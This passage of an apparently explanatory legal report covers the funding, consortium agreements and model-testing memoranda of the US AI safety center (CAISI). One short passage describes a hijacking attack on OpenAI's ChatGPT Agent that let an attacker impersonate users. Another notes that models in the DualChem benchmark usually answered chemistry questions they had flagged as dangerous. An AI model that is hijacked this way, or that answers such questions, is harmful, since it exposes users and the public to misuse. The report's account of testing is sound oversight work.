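This is a duty to notify the committees, and it does not require their agreement. The explanatory statement goes further and directs agencies not to cut or reprogram the programs it lists without the committees' prior approval, according to Federal Budget IQ. That demand is political rather than legally binding, because the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress can override an executive decision only by passing a law, so two committees cannot give themselves a veto.

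Failing to notify can still be serious, because the money is not legally available until the notice period has ended. In 2010 GAO found that the Secret Service had violated the Antideficiency Act by reprogramming money to protect presidential candidates without proper notice, even though the agency plainly had the power to protect them.

The notice provision is relevant because NIST described the institute's launch as a "reprogramming." If NIST moved money to start a new program in late 2023, it should have told the appropriations committees first. Whether the funding was lawful is doubtful for the four months before March 2024. After that, NIST's position was much stronger, because the committees had described the institute in their explanatory statement and NIST was following their plan.

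No notice about the institute appears to be public. NIST's *Budget Estimates, Fiscal Year 2025* (2024) records, under the organization chart, that the department notified Congress of an earlier reorganization on 13 February 2023, almost nine months before it announced the institute. This shows that Commerce was used to giving such notices. The lack of a public notice is weak evidence that Commerce failed to give one for the institute, since agencies usually send these notices directly to the committees and do not publish them. The letter from Lucas and Lofgren shows that members of Congress knew about the institute by December, but Lucas and Lofgren led the Science Committee, and section 505 requires notice to the appropriators.

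The two name changes raise a similar question. A secretary can argue that section 505 does not apply to a new name alone, because it restricts only "a reprogramming of funds" and changing a name moves hardly any money. An appropriator could reply that Congress would not have listed renaming if an agency could avoid the rule so easily. The first reading is closer to the text, but a cautious agency would give notice either way.

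In 2026, the center's new name was in use within 13 days of Trump's order on "super intelligence." A 30-day notice period that began after the order could not have ended by then. Commerce must have given notice before Trump signed the order, decided that it did not need to, or missed the requirement.

The reported plan to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House could also require notice, if it involves reprogramming money to relocate employees. It also raises a question under the purpose rule, because GAO concluded in 1985 that an agency generally cannot lend employees to another agency without reimbursement unless their work there serves the lending agency's own purposes or costs it very little. NIST could probably keep paying an official who briefed the White House on model tests, but it would have more trouble paying one who spent the year drafting general AI policy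 for the president.

The committees also asked agencies for plans showing how they would divide their money, due within 45 days of the fiscal 2026 act becoming law. That happened in January, so NIST's plan was due in March. In mid-June, Gates and Szakal still listed it as under review in the executive branch. A late plan makes it harder for the committees to check whether NIST is giving the center the money they described, but it does not make the center's spending unlawful under the purpose rule.

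### The Technology Modernization Fund award

In July 2024 the institute received $10 million from a second source, the Technology Modernization Fund (TMF). The General Services Administration (GSA) runs this fund, which finances agencies' technology projects on the recommendation of a board of senior officials.

Congress created the Technology Modernization Fund in the Modernizing Government Technology Act of 2017, mainly to help agencies improve, retire or replace existing computer systems. The act also lets the fund pay for technology products and services that agencies can use to improve efficiency and cybersecurity across the government. This second purpose is the best legal basis for the institute's award, because the institute had no existing system to replace.

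The government justified the funding on the grounds that agencies had no standard way to evaluate AI systems before using them, according to GSA's *Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance*. If the institute built tests that every agency could use, the Labor and Education Departments would not each have to develop their own. GSA predicted savings of billions of dollars but did not show how it reached that figure.

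The award was unusual for the Technology Modernization Fund. Its other new projects that year included a health records system for a veterans' retirement home and a replacement for the Labor Department's 20-year-old claims-processing system. The fund's *2024 Annual Report* said it was expanding "beyond traditional modernization efforts" and described the institute as a central resource to help agencies adopt AI.

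Winfree also claimed that the institute had "diverted" this money from targeted technology upgrades to pay for the general operations of a new regulator. The fund made the award openly through its own process, so "diverted" is misleading, and the institute was not a regulator. But he had a reasonable point about the money's purpose, because the announced work included technical research, guidance on AI safety and tests of models and safeguards, not all of which is obviously a technology product or service for federal agencies.

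The award is fairly easy to defend if NIST spent it on software that agencies could use to test an AI system before buying it, but harder to defend if NIST spent it on studying whether an unreleased model could help someone make a pathogen. Some work could serve both purposes, since a test of whether a model resists malicious instructions is useful to its developer and to an agency thinking of buying it. NIST does not appear to have published a breakdown of the spending, so the public record does not show whether all of it fit the fund's purposes.

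A statute permitted the award, though a critic could also argue that it got around Congress. Representatives Haley Stevens and Jay Obernolte had asked for an extra $10 million for the institute in the fiscal 2024 appropriation, and Stevens told FedScoop that Congress had not provided it. A few months later, the executive branch provided the same amount from the TMF. Federal law generally bars an agency from augmenting its appropriation with money from another source unless a statute permits it, but Congress created the TMF specifically to give money to other agencies. The $10 million ceiling did not block the award either, since it was only in the explanatory statement and concerned NIST's own appropriation.

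If GAO found that some of the spending fell outside the fund's purposes, NIST could probably correct this by charging that work to its research account, provided the account had enough money left from the right period. An improper charge becomes an Antideficiency Act violation when no proper appropriation can cover it. The size of NIST's research account made a violation unlikely, though correcting the charges would have left less money for other laboratories.

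### A loan or a grant?

GSA did not give repayment terms when it announced the award. Stevens called the money a "one-time grant," while Transformer called it a loan in July 2026. Both descriptions may be partly right. Under the 2017 act, agencies were expected to repay their awards under written agreements. After Congress put $1 billion into the fund in 2021, officials began allowing some projects to repay only part of their awards, or very little. The terms of the institute's agreement do not appear to be public.

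The award's value depends on the repayment terms. If NIST must repay all $10 million over five years, for example, it will owe an average of $2 million a year from later budgets. That would take a fifth of a $10 million annual allocation, unless NIST found the money elsewhere in its research account. If NIST has to repay very little, the award was close to the grant Stevens described.

Transformer estimated the center's funding for 2026 at about $15 million. It added the $10 million from appropriations to half of the $10 million loan, which it said was split across two years:

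$10 million + ($10 million ÷ 2) = $15 million

The Associated Press's $10 million figure probably counts only the appropriated share. Neither that figure nor the $15 million includes any fees from consortium members or the value of free access to developers' models. The $15 million is temporary. Once the center has used the loan, its funding falls back to $10 million unless Congress or NIST provides more, and it may then have to repay the loan.

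### The $337 million in broadband money

Winfree's third claim was the most serious. He wrote that the institute "appears to be benefiting" from $337 million that the administration had repurposed from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program. Congress created that program in 2021 to extend high-speed internet to places without it, and another Commerce agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, runs it.

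Commerce would have broken the law if it had moved the broadband money to the institute without a statute allowing the transfer, because Congress had appropriated that money to a different account for a different purpose. The secretary's power to move unspent funds under the 1950 reorganization plan would not have been enough, because it covers only reorganizations, and paying for AI testing with broadband money is not a reorganization.

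The claim is very hard to reconcile with NIST's budget. NIST's June 2024 budget presentation listed up to $10 million from the research account for the institute's launch in fiscal 2024. The claimed sum is almost 34 times that ceiling and about 39% of NIST's total funding for laboratory programs that year. The institute still had only about 30 employees in early 2025. Stevens, who supported the institute, complained in July 2024 that it needed "consistent and sufficient appropriations," an unlikely complaint if it had just received a third of a billion dollars.

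Winfree did not say how the money moved, which law Commerce used, or how much the institute received. He may have been referring to a wider AI-related change in the broadband program's budget. Without a record of a transfer to NIST, there is no good reason to believe that broadband money paid for the institute.

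## The research agreement behind the consortium

The institute also drew on resources from outside the government through its research consortium. More than 280 organizations joined and agreed to contribute expertise, data, AI models or other help. Members normally signed a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), which Congress created for federal laboratories in 1986.

NIST routinely runs consortia. In May 2026, two days before it relaunched its AI consortium, it announced another on measurement methods for testing food (NIST, 2026).

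### What Congress allows in a CRADA

Under section 3710a of title 15, a federal agency may let the director of any laboratory it operates sign CRADAs. GovInfo's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade § 3710a* defines a laboratory as a facility used by a federal agency, with research, development or engineering by federal employees as a substantial purpose. NIST easily meets this definition, but a White House office that mainly gave policy advice would not. If officials moved the center's work to such an office, they would still need NIST or another laboratory to sign.

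The partner can be a company, university, foundation, state government or almost any other person or body. The director must give special consideration to small businesses and prefer American business units that agree to manufacture the resulting products mostly in the United States. If a foreign company or government controls the partner, the director should also consider, where appropriate, whether that foreign government lets American organizations sign similar agreements. This consideration does not bar foreign partners, and NIST encourages foreign organizations to apply to the AI consortium, subject to screening.

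The government may contribute staff, services, equipment, facilities and intellectual property, but it may not pay its partners. NIST therefore could not have used the consortium's agreement for the research awards that Lucas and Lofgren asked about in December 2023. It would have needed a grant, a contract or something similar.

Partners, however, may pay the government. NIST can keep the money and spend it on the joint research, despite the general rule against adding outside money to an appropriation. It can also use the money to hire people who do not count toward the agency's staffing limits.

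A CRADA must be for specified research or development consistent with the laboratory's mission, so signing one with a company would not settle the doubts about whether NIST's statutes cover weapons-related tests.

The department can also keep some control over what its laboratories sign. If the secretary wants a chance to review an agreement, the agreement must include a 30-day period in which the secretary can block it or require changes. The secretary must explain either decision to the laboratory in writing, but not to the public.

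#### Inventions

Suppose a NIST scientist and a company's engineer together invent a way to detect hidden backdoors in AI models. Under the statute's usual terms, the company could choose an exclusive license for an agreed field of use, such as banking software, and the government would keep a free license. If the engineer had invented it alone, the company could keep the patent and would normally give the government a free license. These terms suit a laboratory developing a product with one manufacturer, but they would be awkward for 280 organizations trying to agree on common tests.

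#### Protection from disclosure

Subsection (c)(7) distinguishes between confidential information that a partner brings to the work and information that the work produces. NIST may not disclose a partner's trade secrets or confidential commercial or financial information. This is stronger than the Freedom of Information Act, which lets an agency withhold such information but does not itself require it to.

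If information from the research would have counted as a trade secret or as confidential had it come from the partner, the laboratory's director may protect it from disclosure for up to five years, including under the Freedom of Information Act. Since 2021, agencies have been able to authorize up to 30 years of protection in total when a technology could reasonably need that long to reach the market. Congress gave nuclear technology as an example.

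If a developer gave NIST a description of its model's safeguards, NIST could not publish it. If NIST's staff then found a way around those safeguards, NIST could probably keep the weakness secret for five years, provided the developer would itself have treated it as confidential. The statute does not require NIST to do so. The protection is useful to developers, and it could also be useful to an administration that would rather not publish.

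Subsection (c)(7) restricts disclosure and does not mention use. It is unclear whether NIST would be "disclosing" a developer's information by passing it to the Commerce Department's export control officials.

### NIST's terms for members

NIST wrote a template for the consortium's agreement in December 2023. Clause 2.2 covers NIST's authority to sign. Most of the other important clauses settle matters that section 3710a leaves to the parties.

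Clause 3.5 sets a fee of $1,000 a year. With 280 members, the most it could raise is roughly:

280 × $1,000 = $280,000 a year

That would pay for one or two experienced researchers and is less than 3% of the $10 million the committees assigned to the office. The members' time, data and models were presumably worth far more to NIST. It is unclear whether new members still pay. NIST does not mention a fee on its current page for applicants, but it did not mention one in the November 2023 notice either.

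Clauses 3.6 and 3.7 give NIST the final say. This partly answers the objection that AI companies were helping to write tests that might later embarrass them. Members could propose a method that made their own models look good, but NIST did not have to accept it. The clauses do little, however, to prevent companies from swaying NIST if they supply most of the technical expertise in a working group.

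NIST's control may also help it under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, a 1972 law that generally requires groups giving collective advice to an agency to have a charter, balanced membership and open meetings. The law does not cover people who only carry out research with an agency or advise it individually. A critic could argue that some of the consortium's groups come close to giving collective advice, since one current group is meant to "identify and prioritize gaps" in the science of evaluating AI. NIST's best reply is that the members contribute to research NIST directs and do not vote on recommendations.

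Clause 4.1 covers proprietary information, and clause 4.5 provides for a 30-day review before publication so the parties can spot anything confidential. An organization that has only applied has reason to be more careful, because NIST warned in the 2023 notice that it would not treat anything in an applicant's letter of interest as proprietary. The statutory protection for a partner's secrets may not protect an applicant either, because it covers parties "participating in" a CRADA.

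Clause 5.1 puts inventions in the public domain, so anyone can use them without a license. That makes sense for test methods, which are much less useful as a common standard if one company can charge its competitors for them. The clause is slightly at odds with the statute, under which a laboratory "shall ensure" that its partners have the option of certain licenses. NIST could answer that a member knowingly gives up the option when it signs, and that an invention in the public domain leaves nothing to license. A member that wanted a patent could also do the research outside the consortium.

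The agreement runs until 15 January 2029, about ten weeks after the next presidential election and five days before the next presidential term begins. But under clause 6.2 either side can leave on 30 days' notice. NIST could therefore end its agreements with every member in about a month without asking Congress, and a member that disliked a new administration's priorities could leave just as quickly.

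### Why joining did not mean being tested

Clause 4.6 matters most for the institute's better-known work. It places tests of specific models outside the consortium if they raise national-security concerns, and refers to separate agreements for those tests. A company could therefore join the consortium without agreeing to let the government look for dangerous capabilities in its unreleased models.

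In May 2026, NIST announced that it was restarting a consortium group in which members share ways of measuring and evaluating AI in chemical and biological security. If the group wrote 100 questions about handling toxins and agreed on how to score the answers, that would be ordinary consortium work. If NIST then wanted to test one member's unreleased model on those questions, NIST and that member would need a separate agreement under clause 4.6.

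Both sides would have reason to want this. NIST (2024) listed Amazon, Apple, Bank of America and a technology institute run by the AFL-CIO, the country's largest federation of labor unions, among the consortium's first members. No developer would want to discuss an unfixed weakness in its next model in front of its competitors, and the government would not want to give 280 organizations, some of them foreign, a detailed account of the information a model contains about toxins.

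Anthropic was on the same list, but it and OpenAI still each signed a separate agreement with the institute in August 2024 to cover the testing described in Campus Technology's *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024).

The consortium can still do some testing under Clause 4.6. In the 2023 notice, NIST said it wanted to evaluate "test systems and prototypes" to improve future measurement. A prototype that transcribes speech would rarely raise a national-security concern. A large general-purpose model is harder to classify because it can both summarize a contract and troubleshoot a virology experiment, so the concern depends on which questions the testers ask. NIST would presumably decide such cases, since it has the final say elsewhere in the agreement.

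The 2026 relaunch seems to have left the line between studying methods and testing one company's model roughly where it was. The new national-security research groups do not change it, because they study methods and NIST's disclaimer about commercial products covers the whole consortium.

Clause 4.6 limits what the parties do under this agreement but does not change NIST's authority under its statutes. Because of the clause, the consortium and the sensitive testing are legally independent. If NIST closed the consortium, its testing agreements with developers would stay in force, and a developer that stopped the testing could remain in the consortium.

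### The same agreement under another president

NIST had given Executive Order 14110 as the main reason for the consortium but had based it on statutes, and the members' agreements did not end when Trump revoked the order. On 29 May 2026 NIST published a second notice, which differs from the first mainly in the consortium's name and the reasons given for its work.

| | November 2023 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
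| Name | Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium | NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium |
| Reasons given | Executive Order 14110; NIST's roadmap for its AI risk framework | National AI Initiative Act of 2020; Executive Order 14179; AI Action Plan |
| What the new metrics should promote | "development and responsible use of safe and trustworthy AI" | "the development and use of AI" |
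| What members sign | A consortium CRADA | A consortium CRADA |
| Organizations that cannot legally sign a CRADA | Separate agreement, if NIST chooses | Separate agreement, if NIST chooses |

NIST kept most of its 2023 wording in the sentence about metrics but removed "responsible," "safe" and "trustworthy." FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* described the renaming as part of a continuing shift in approach to AI under Trump. NIST also wrote that the Action Plan "mandated" the work, although the plan only made recommendations. A NIST presentation from that March lists convening the consortium among the tasks the plan gave the agency.

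Besides changing the consortium's name, NIST cut the areas of expertise it asked for from 17 in 2023 to 11 by October 2026. It dropped safety, fairness, red-teaming, trustworthy AI, responsible AI and two areas on how people and society interact with AI, and added security vulnerabilities. It also stopped promising that the consortium's work would be "open and transparent," and instead said it would give members the complete list of activities. The page now uses "super intelligence" everywhere except in the consortium's name.

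Despite these changes, most of the research subjects would be familiar to a supporter of the original consortium. NIST restarted the group on chemical and biological security and set up another with IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research arm, to study misinformation, flawed reasoning and other weaknesses of language models. Other groups work on draft standards, templates for documenting AI systems, and tools for assessing AI's risks and impacts.

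NIST could make the changes without a new law because Congress had never said what the consortium should study. Section 3710a requires only that the research fit the laboratory's mission, and measuring AI fits NIST's mission whether officials call the aim safety or adoption. NIST says on its page for applicants that the consortium's activities may change with "current NIST and U.S. Government priorities."

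### The amendments

Members that had agreed to the earlier research plan still had to accept the new one. In the May notice, NIST wrote that existing members "may be asked" to sign amendments reflecting the consortium's new direction. In its announcement the same day, it said they "must" sign, and MeriTalk reported the same. "Must" is probably closer to the position in practice, because although NIST cannot normally change a signed agreement on its own, it can end the agreement on 30 days' notice if a member refuses the changes.

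By late July, NIST had sent draft amendments to all original members whose agreements were still active. Besides the new scope, the amendment limits what members may say publicly about the consortium to a short prescribed statement, though they may repost NIST's announcements. Anyone planning an outside article, such as an op-ed, is to send NIST the draft for review and clearance. NIST says it will take "appropriate action" against members that go beyond the agreed wording, but does not specify what action.

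Such a rule has a reasonable purpose, because a company could otherwise advertise its membership as though NIST had approved its product. It is harder to defend if NIST uses it against criticism, and the members include universities and advocacy groups that often write about AI policy. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment gives government contractors some protection against losing their contracts for speaking on matters of public concern. It is uncertain how far that would help an unpaid research partner that had agreed to the restriction, but NIST could much more safely police false claims of endorsement than remove a member over a hostile op-ed.

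### What kept going

The agreement lasted better than the work done under it. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs* (2023) records more than 600 letters of interest by mid-January 2024. When NIST updated the page in June 2025, it was not accepting new letters. In July 2026, NIST said it expected the consortium's activities to "resume in earnest" in August, which suggests that they had slowed considerably. Neither the members' agreements nor section 3710a required NIST to keep the groups active.

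The agreements still made it easier to start again. NIST already had a list of willing organizations with signed contracts, so it could send them an amendment instead of recruiting a new consortium. Agreements still on the template's original term will expire five days before the 2029 inauguration. Unless NIST extends them, the president elected in 2028 will have less to build on, though NIST's power to sign new ones has no expiry date.

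## The agreements to test developers' models

The consortium's agreement left sensitive tests of individual models to separate agreements. The institute announced the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, on 29 August 2024. Each company signed a memorandum of understanding (MOU), a written statement of how parties intend to work together. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each MOU set up a framework for the institute to receive the company's major new models before and after their public release. The institute and the companies would also research together how to measure and reduce the models' risks. The institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies.

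OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, welcomed "pre-release testing of our future models" in a statement quoted by SC Media. Sixteen companies had already made voluntary safety commitments to the Biden administration, but the memoranda went further by letting the government review the models, as FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* pointed out.

Neither memorandum appears to be public, so it is unclear which models count as "major," how early the institute receives them, whether a company may refuse a particular test, who decides what to publish, and how either side can leave. Any account of these terms, including the one below, is inferred from the announcements, the tests that followed and NIST's other agreements.

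### What kind of agreement a memorandum is

Whether an agreement with a federal agency is binding does not depend on its title. A court asked to enforce one would look for an offer and acceptance, an exchange of something valuable, an intention to be bound, and an official with authority to commit the government. Some memoranda of understanding have all of these, though many have none.

The 2024 memoranda could be CRADAs, some other agreement under NIST's statutes, or statements of intent that no court would enforce. The differences matter most when the parties fall out:

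| | CRADA | Other agreement under NIST's statutes | Statement of intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding force | Binds both sides | Binds both sides if it has the elements of a contract | None |
| Leaving | On the notice in the agreement, such as the consortium's 30 days | On whatever terms the parties negotiated | At any time |
| Confidentiality | NIST must protect the partner's secrets and may protect the results for up to five years | General law, plus any promises in the agreement | General law only |
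| New administration | Inherits the agreement and can end it under its terms | Inherits the agreement and can end it under its terms | Can ignore it |

The agreements with developers are probably not CRADAs, because NIST tends to use that term when it signs one and did not use it when it announced these agreements. In March 2026 the center announced a CRADA with OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops software for working with confidential data. Its partnership with Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, is also a CRADA, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The missing term is only weak evidence, since a short memorandum could accompany a longer agreement that NIST did not mention.

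"Memorandum of understanding" is a slightly odd name for these agreements. On a page for another of its programs, *Engage with Us* (2026), NIST describes such memoranda as general understandings between itself and "other government entities," which Anthropic and OpenAI are not. NIST also says there that it does not require a formal agreement to collaborate, so it could have tested a willing company's model without signing anything, though few companies would have been comfortable with that.

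The most likely arrangement is a mostly nonbinding memorandum combined with a binding promise of confidentiality, in the same document or a separate one. A developer would want enforceable confidentiality terms before it let outsiders examine an unreleased model, but it would have much less reason to bind itself to provide every future model. NIST's statutes let it sign either kind of document.

Even if an agreement were fully binding, its main obligations would be hard to enforce. A company that sues the United States for breach of contract can usually win money but not a court order making the agency do what it promised. If OpenAI withheld a model, the government would have to prove that it lost money because a test never happened, or persuade a judge to order the company to hand over unreleased software under a research agreement, and neither seems likely.

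### From access to publication

The test of o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering, shows how the 2024 arrangement worked. OpenAI gave the American and British institutes access to the model before releasing it. Their staff had limited time to test it on cyberattacks, biology, and software and AI development.

In one of the cyber tests, the American institute gave o1 a set of 40 publicly available security challenges. The model solved 18 of them (45%), while the best of the earlier models used for comparison solved 14 (35%). o1 was the only model in the comparison to solve three of the challenges, all in cryptography.

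The institutes gave OpenAI their findings before the release on 5 December 2024. They published a joint report on 18 December and described the results as preliminary. They had also given Anthropic their findings before it released its upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 22 October, and published their report four weeks after that release.

Publishing the results only after the release protected the companies' plans but prevented outsiders from using the results to argue for a delay. OpenAI alone decided whether to release o1, and neither it nor NIST described the memorandum as giving the institute a veto.

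In September 2025, OpenAI wrote that the center had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. An attacker who combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking the agent could take control of the agent's computer session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of receiving the report.

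NIST published far less about this than OpenAI did. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) mentions security issues in both companies' systems, credits the center's work with the UK institute, and refers readers to the companies' own posts for the improvements. Letting a developer repair a flaw before anyone describes it publicly is sensible, but if only the developer publishes the details, the public will learn only about the flaws the developer is willing to discuss.

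By May 2026 the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It is hard to judge how much the evaluations changed the models. Transformer noted that OpenAI, in its published safety document for GPT 5.6, and Anthropic, in its own for Mythos and Fable, each credit the UK institute with finding multiple vulnerabilities and the center with none. The center may have found less, or the companies may have omitted its findings because the findings were classified or because the government asked them to.

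The last step, publication, mostly stopped that June. In a letter dated 26 June, Senator Budd asked Cairncross and Kratsios at the White House, rather than the secretary of commerce, about the reported halt (Senator Budd's office, 2026). The halt does not seem to have covered everything, since the center's page lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that came out on 16 June, according to NIST.

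On 28 October 2026, Scale released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that it had developed with the center. The questions are deliberately ambiguous, because the same laboratory process can often make a useful material or a dangerous one. Scale tested about 30 leading models, which answered roughly half the questions correctly. The best model answered about 67% correctly. FedScoop reported that models usually answered even the questions they had identified as potentially dangerous.

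The government had chosen chemistry as the subject, so the center influenced research that it did not publish itself. Scale could publish average scores on its own benchmark, but it had no evident right to publish the center's findings on models that developers supplied with the safeguards removed.

### Keeping a developer's secrets

Developers often hand over versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. A model with normal safeguards may refuse to explain how to grow a virus, which leaves the tester unsure whether it could. These versions let the tester measure that ability directly. Through them, federal employees also get access to something the developer would never sell, and learn a good deal about an unannounced product.

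The main protection is the Trade Secrets Act, section 1905 of title 18 of the U.S. Code. A federal employee who discloses a company's trade secrets or certain other confidential business information without legal authorization commits a crime punishable by up to a year in prison and loses the job. The act covers what employees learn by examining something as well as what a company tells them, so it probably covers a secret weakness that the center's staff discover. It applies whether or not the developer has signed anything.

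A developer cannot sue under section 1905 itself, but the Supreme Court held in *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* that a company can ask a court to review an agency's decision to release its information. The Court also refused to treat the housekeeping statute as authority for disclosure, so a secretary of commerce could not make it lawful to publish a developer's secrets just by issuing a departmental rule under that statute.

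Outsiders can also request the center's records under the Freedom of Information Act. Exemption 4 lets an agency withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information "obtained from a person," and a company counts as a person. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. A developer's description of its safeguards would qualify if the memorandum or a separate agreement promised confidentiality.

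Test results are harder to withhold, because NIST's staff produce them. Exemption 4 may still apply if a score reveals something the developer provided in confidence. Otherwise NIST might turn to exemption 5, which covers many internal government documents, but purely factual results often fall outside it. In *Department of the Interior v. Klamath Water Users Protective Association* (2001), the Supreme Court refused to treat documents exchanged with outside parties as internal when those parties were pursuing their own interests. A report that the center sends to a developer for the developer's benefit could well fall outside exemption 5 for the same reason.

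A CRADA would largely solve this problem by protecting results for five years. If the developers' agreements are not CRADAs, their test results are more exposed to information requests than the consortium's research is, despite their sensitivity. Classification would protect only the results that meet the criteria for national-security secrets.

In March 2025 the conservative legal group ADF (2025) asked NIST for all communications between the institute's staff and consortium members that contained certain terms, including "misinformation." Anthropic was a consortium member, so such a request could cover emails about testing its models if they contained one of those terms.

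Someone could also request the memoranda themselves. Under a 1987 executive order, NIST would generally have to notify the company before releasing information the company had marked confidential. But an agency must release any part of a record it cannot justify withholding, and a clause on the notice a party must give before leaving is unlikely to be a trade secret. A court might also find that terms NIST had drafted were not "obtained from" the company. The law therefore does not obviously require the full text to stay secret.

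The center is also looking for ways to test models while it and developers reveal less to each other. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) describes an agreement under which the center and OpenMined are studying how to test a model when the model, the data or the questions must stay confidential. A developer might let the center run a test without giving it a copy of the model, and the center might keep its questions hidden from the developer. If this worked well, both sides would have less need for secrecy law to protect what they share.

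### Free models and standard questions

Developers appear to give the center access without charge. Suppose one evaluation uses computing that would normally cost $50,000. Forty of them would then be worth

40 × $50,000 = $2 million

which is a fifth of the center's annual $10 million. The figure for one evaluation is only an illustration, but it shows why free access could raise a question about money. The rule against augmenting an appropriation also covers gifts, unless a statute lets the agency accept them.

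Section 272(c)(7) of title 15 lets NIST accept donated equipment and visiting researchers from industry, and section 1522 lets the Secretary of Commerce accept gifts of property to help the department's work. Access to a model over the internet is not quite equipment, and lawyers could debate whether temporary use counts as a gift of property. The power to make cooperative research arrangements is a firmer legal basis for accepting access, because each side normally contributes something to joint research.

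Section 1342 of title 31, part of the Antideficiency Act, separately bars agencies from accepting "voluntary services" except in emergencies involving human life or property. This could matter when a developer's engineers help the center connect its tests to a model. The government has long read the ban as aimed at people who work without an agreement and might later demand payment. If the company agrees in writing beforehand to help without pay, its services are "gratuitous" and generally lawful. A signed memorandum is useful for this reason alone if it includes that promise.

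NIST could argue that the access is not a gift because the developer receives expert feedback in return. But that could weaken a defense that the memorandum is only a statement of intent, because exchanging access for feedback looks more like a contract. NIST would be safest relying on its powers to accept contributions and do joint research, which do not depend on how a court classifies the memorandum.

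The Paperwork Reduction Act applies if the center starts sending developers standard questionnaires. An agency normally needs approval from the White House budget office before it asks identical questions of ten or more people or companies within a year, even if answering is voluntary. Approval usually takes several months and two rounds of public comment, so a company may release its next model before the process ends.

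Five developers are known to have agreements, so the center could send all five the same 30 questions about training data and stay below the limit of ten. But the budget office's rules presume that a request to all or most of an industry reaches at least ten companies. NIST could rebut the presumption if fewer than ten American companies build models of the relevant kind, but it would have more trouble if it also sent the questionnaire to smaller developers. Asking one company about an unusual result in its own test does not raise this problem.

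Testing the model is mostly outside the act, because the center examines a product rather than asking its maker for facts. The rules expressly exempt samples of products and general requests for comments in the Federal Register. The second exemption let NIST ask the public about the security of AI agents in January 2026 without counting the replies.

### Sharing results with other agencies and Britain

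The 2026 agreements involve more of the government than the 2024 announcement suggested. Evaluators from other agencies may take part in the tests, and they regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, the center's group of government experts on AI and national security. NIST says the agreements also support testing in classified settings, although the center's published duties give it the lead only on unclassified evaluations.

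A developer that signs such an agreement presumably consents to some sharing within the government. One announced purpose is to give the government a clear understanding of AI capabilities, so a developer has reason to expect that the center might tell senior officials if its new model were unusually good at hacking. The Trade Secrets Act still applies to employees of other agencies who receive the information, but it is less clear how they may use it. That could matter a great deal to a company that sells to one of those agencies or needs an export license from Commerce.

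Classified testing has a drawback for the developer too. If the center classifies a finding, engineers without security clearances may be unable to read about a weakness in a model they built. The company would need cleared staff or an unclassified version of the finding before it could fix the weakness.

The Trade Secrets Act applies to people working for the US government, so it does not cover British testers. The developer's consent is therefore the safest basis for sharing its secrets with them. The two institutes signed their own memorandum in April 2024, and the UK institute was the first to share test results under it. That June, it tested the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet and gave the results to the American institute before the model's release, as Anthropic explained in a post quoted by MeriTalk. The American institute announced its own agreement with Anthropic two months later.

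The agreement between the two governments could not force Anthropic to supply a model or remove any confidentiality the company had been promised. Developers can deal with this by signing agreements in both countries. Microsoft announced agreements with the center and the UK institute together in 2026. When Scale AI announced its partnership, it described a similar approach in which a developer could take a test once and share the results with a network of AI safety institutes "if desired."

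### The agreements since 2026

On 5 May 2026, the center announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had renegotiated earlier agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities; according to MeriTalk, these were the 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The old terms are unpublished, and the new ones appear to be too.

The announcements suggest a change in emphasis. In 2024 NIST wrote mostly about safety risks and ways to reduce them, and in 2026 about national security, international competition and voluntary product improvements. One can only infer that the contractual terms changed in the same way, but NIST would have had little reason to renegotiate them if they had not changed at all.

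Microsoft gave the fullest public account of what a developer had agreed to do. Its post *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes joint work on adversarial testing, which looks for unexpected behavior and ways to misuse a model. Microsoft and NIST would develop shared datasets and procedures so that different testers could repeat each other's work. The post mentions testing Microsoft's most advanced models but gives no schedule and does not promise access before release, whereas the center's announcement refers to evaluations before models are publicly available.

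The department then took its announcement down. On 11 May the link led to an error message and later to the center's own website (Rozen, 2026, *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*). Officials told the center's staff to remove the page but did not explain why, according to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*, which described a struggle among the Commerce Department, national security officials and aides who opposed regulation.

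Deleting the announcement did not by itself end the agreements. To leave, a party would have to follow any exit terms or at least stop cooperating, and neither the companies nor the center announced doing so. The deletion did make it harder for outsiders to learn what the government had arranged, because the announcement was almost the only official description of the agreements.

As of December 2026, the developers with publicly announced agreements are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Meta had not signed one by late June, when a spokesperson said it expected to sign soon, according to The Next Web (2026). No announcement of a signing seems to have followed. It is unclear whether Meta meant an agreement with the center or one under the voluntary access framework in Trump's June order, which Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) noted gave the center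 no role. The White House had not released that framework either by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so a company's obligations under the two arrangements are hard to compare.

### How much stability a signature gives

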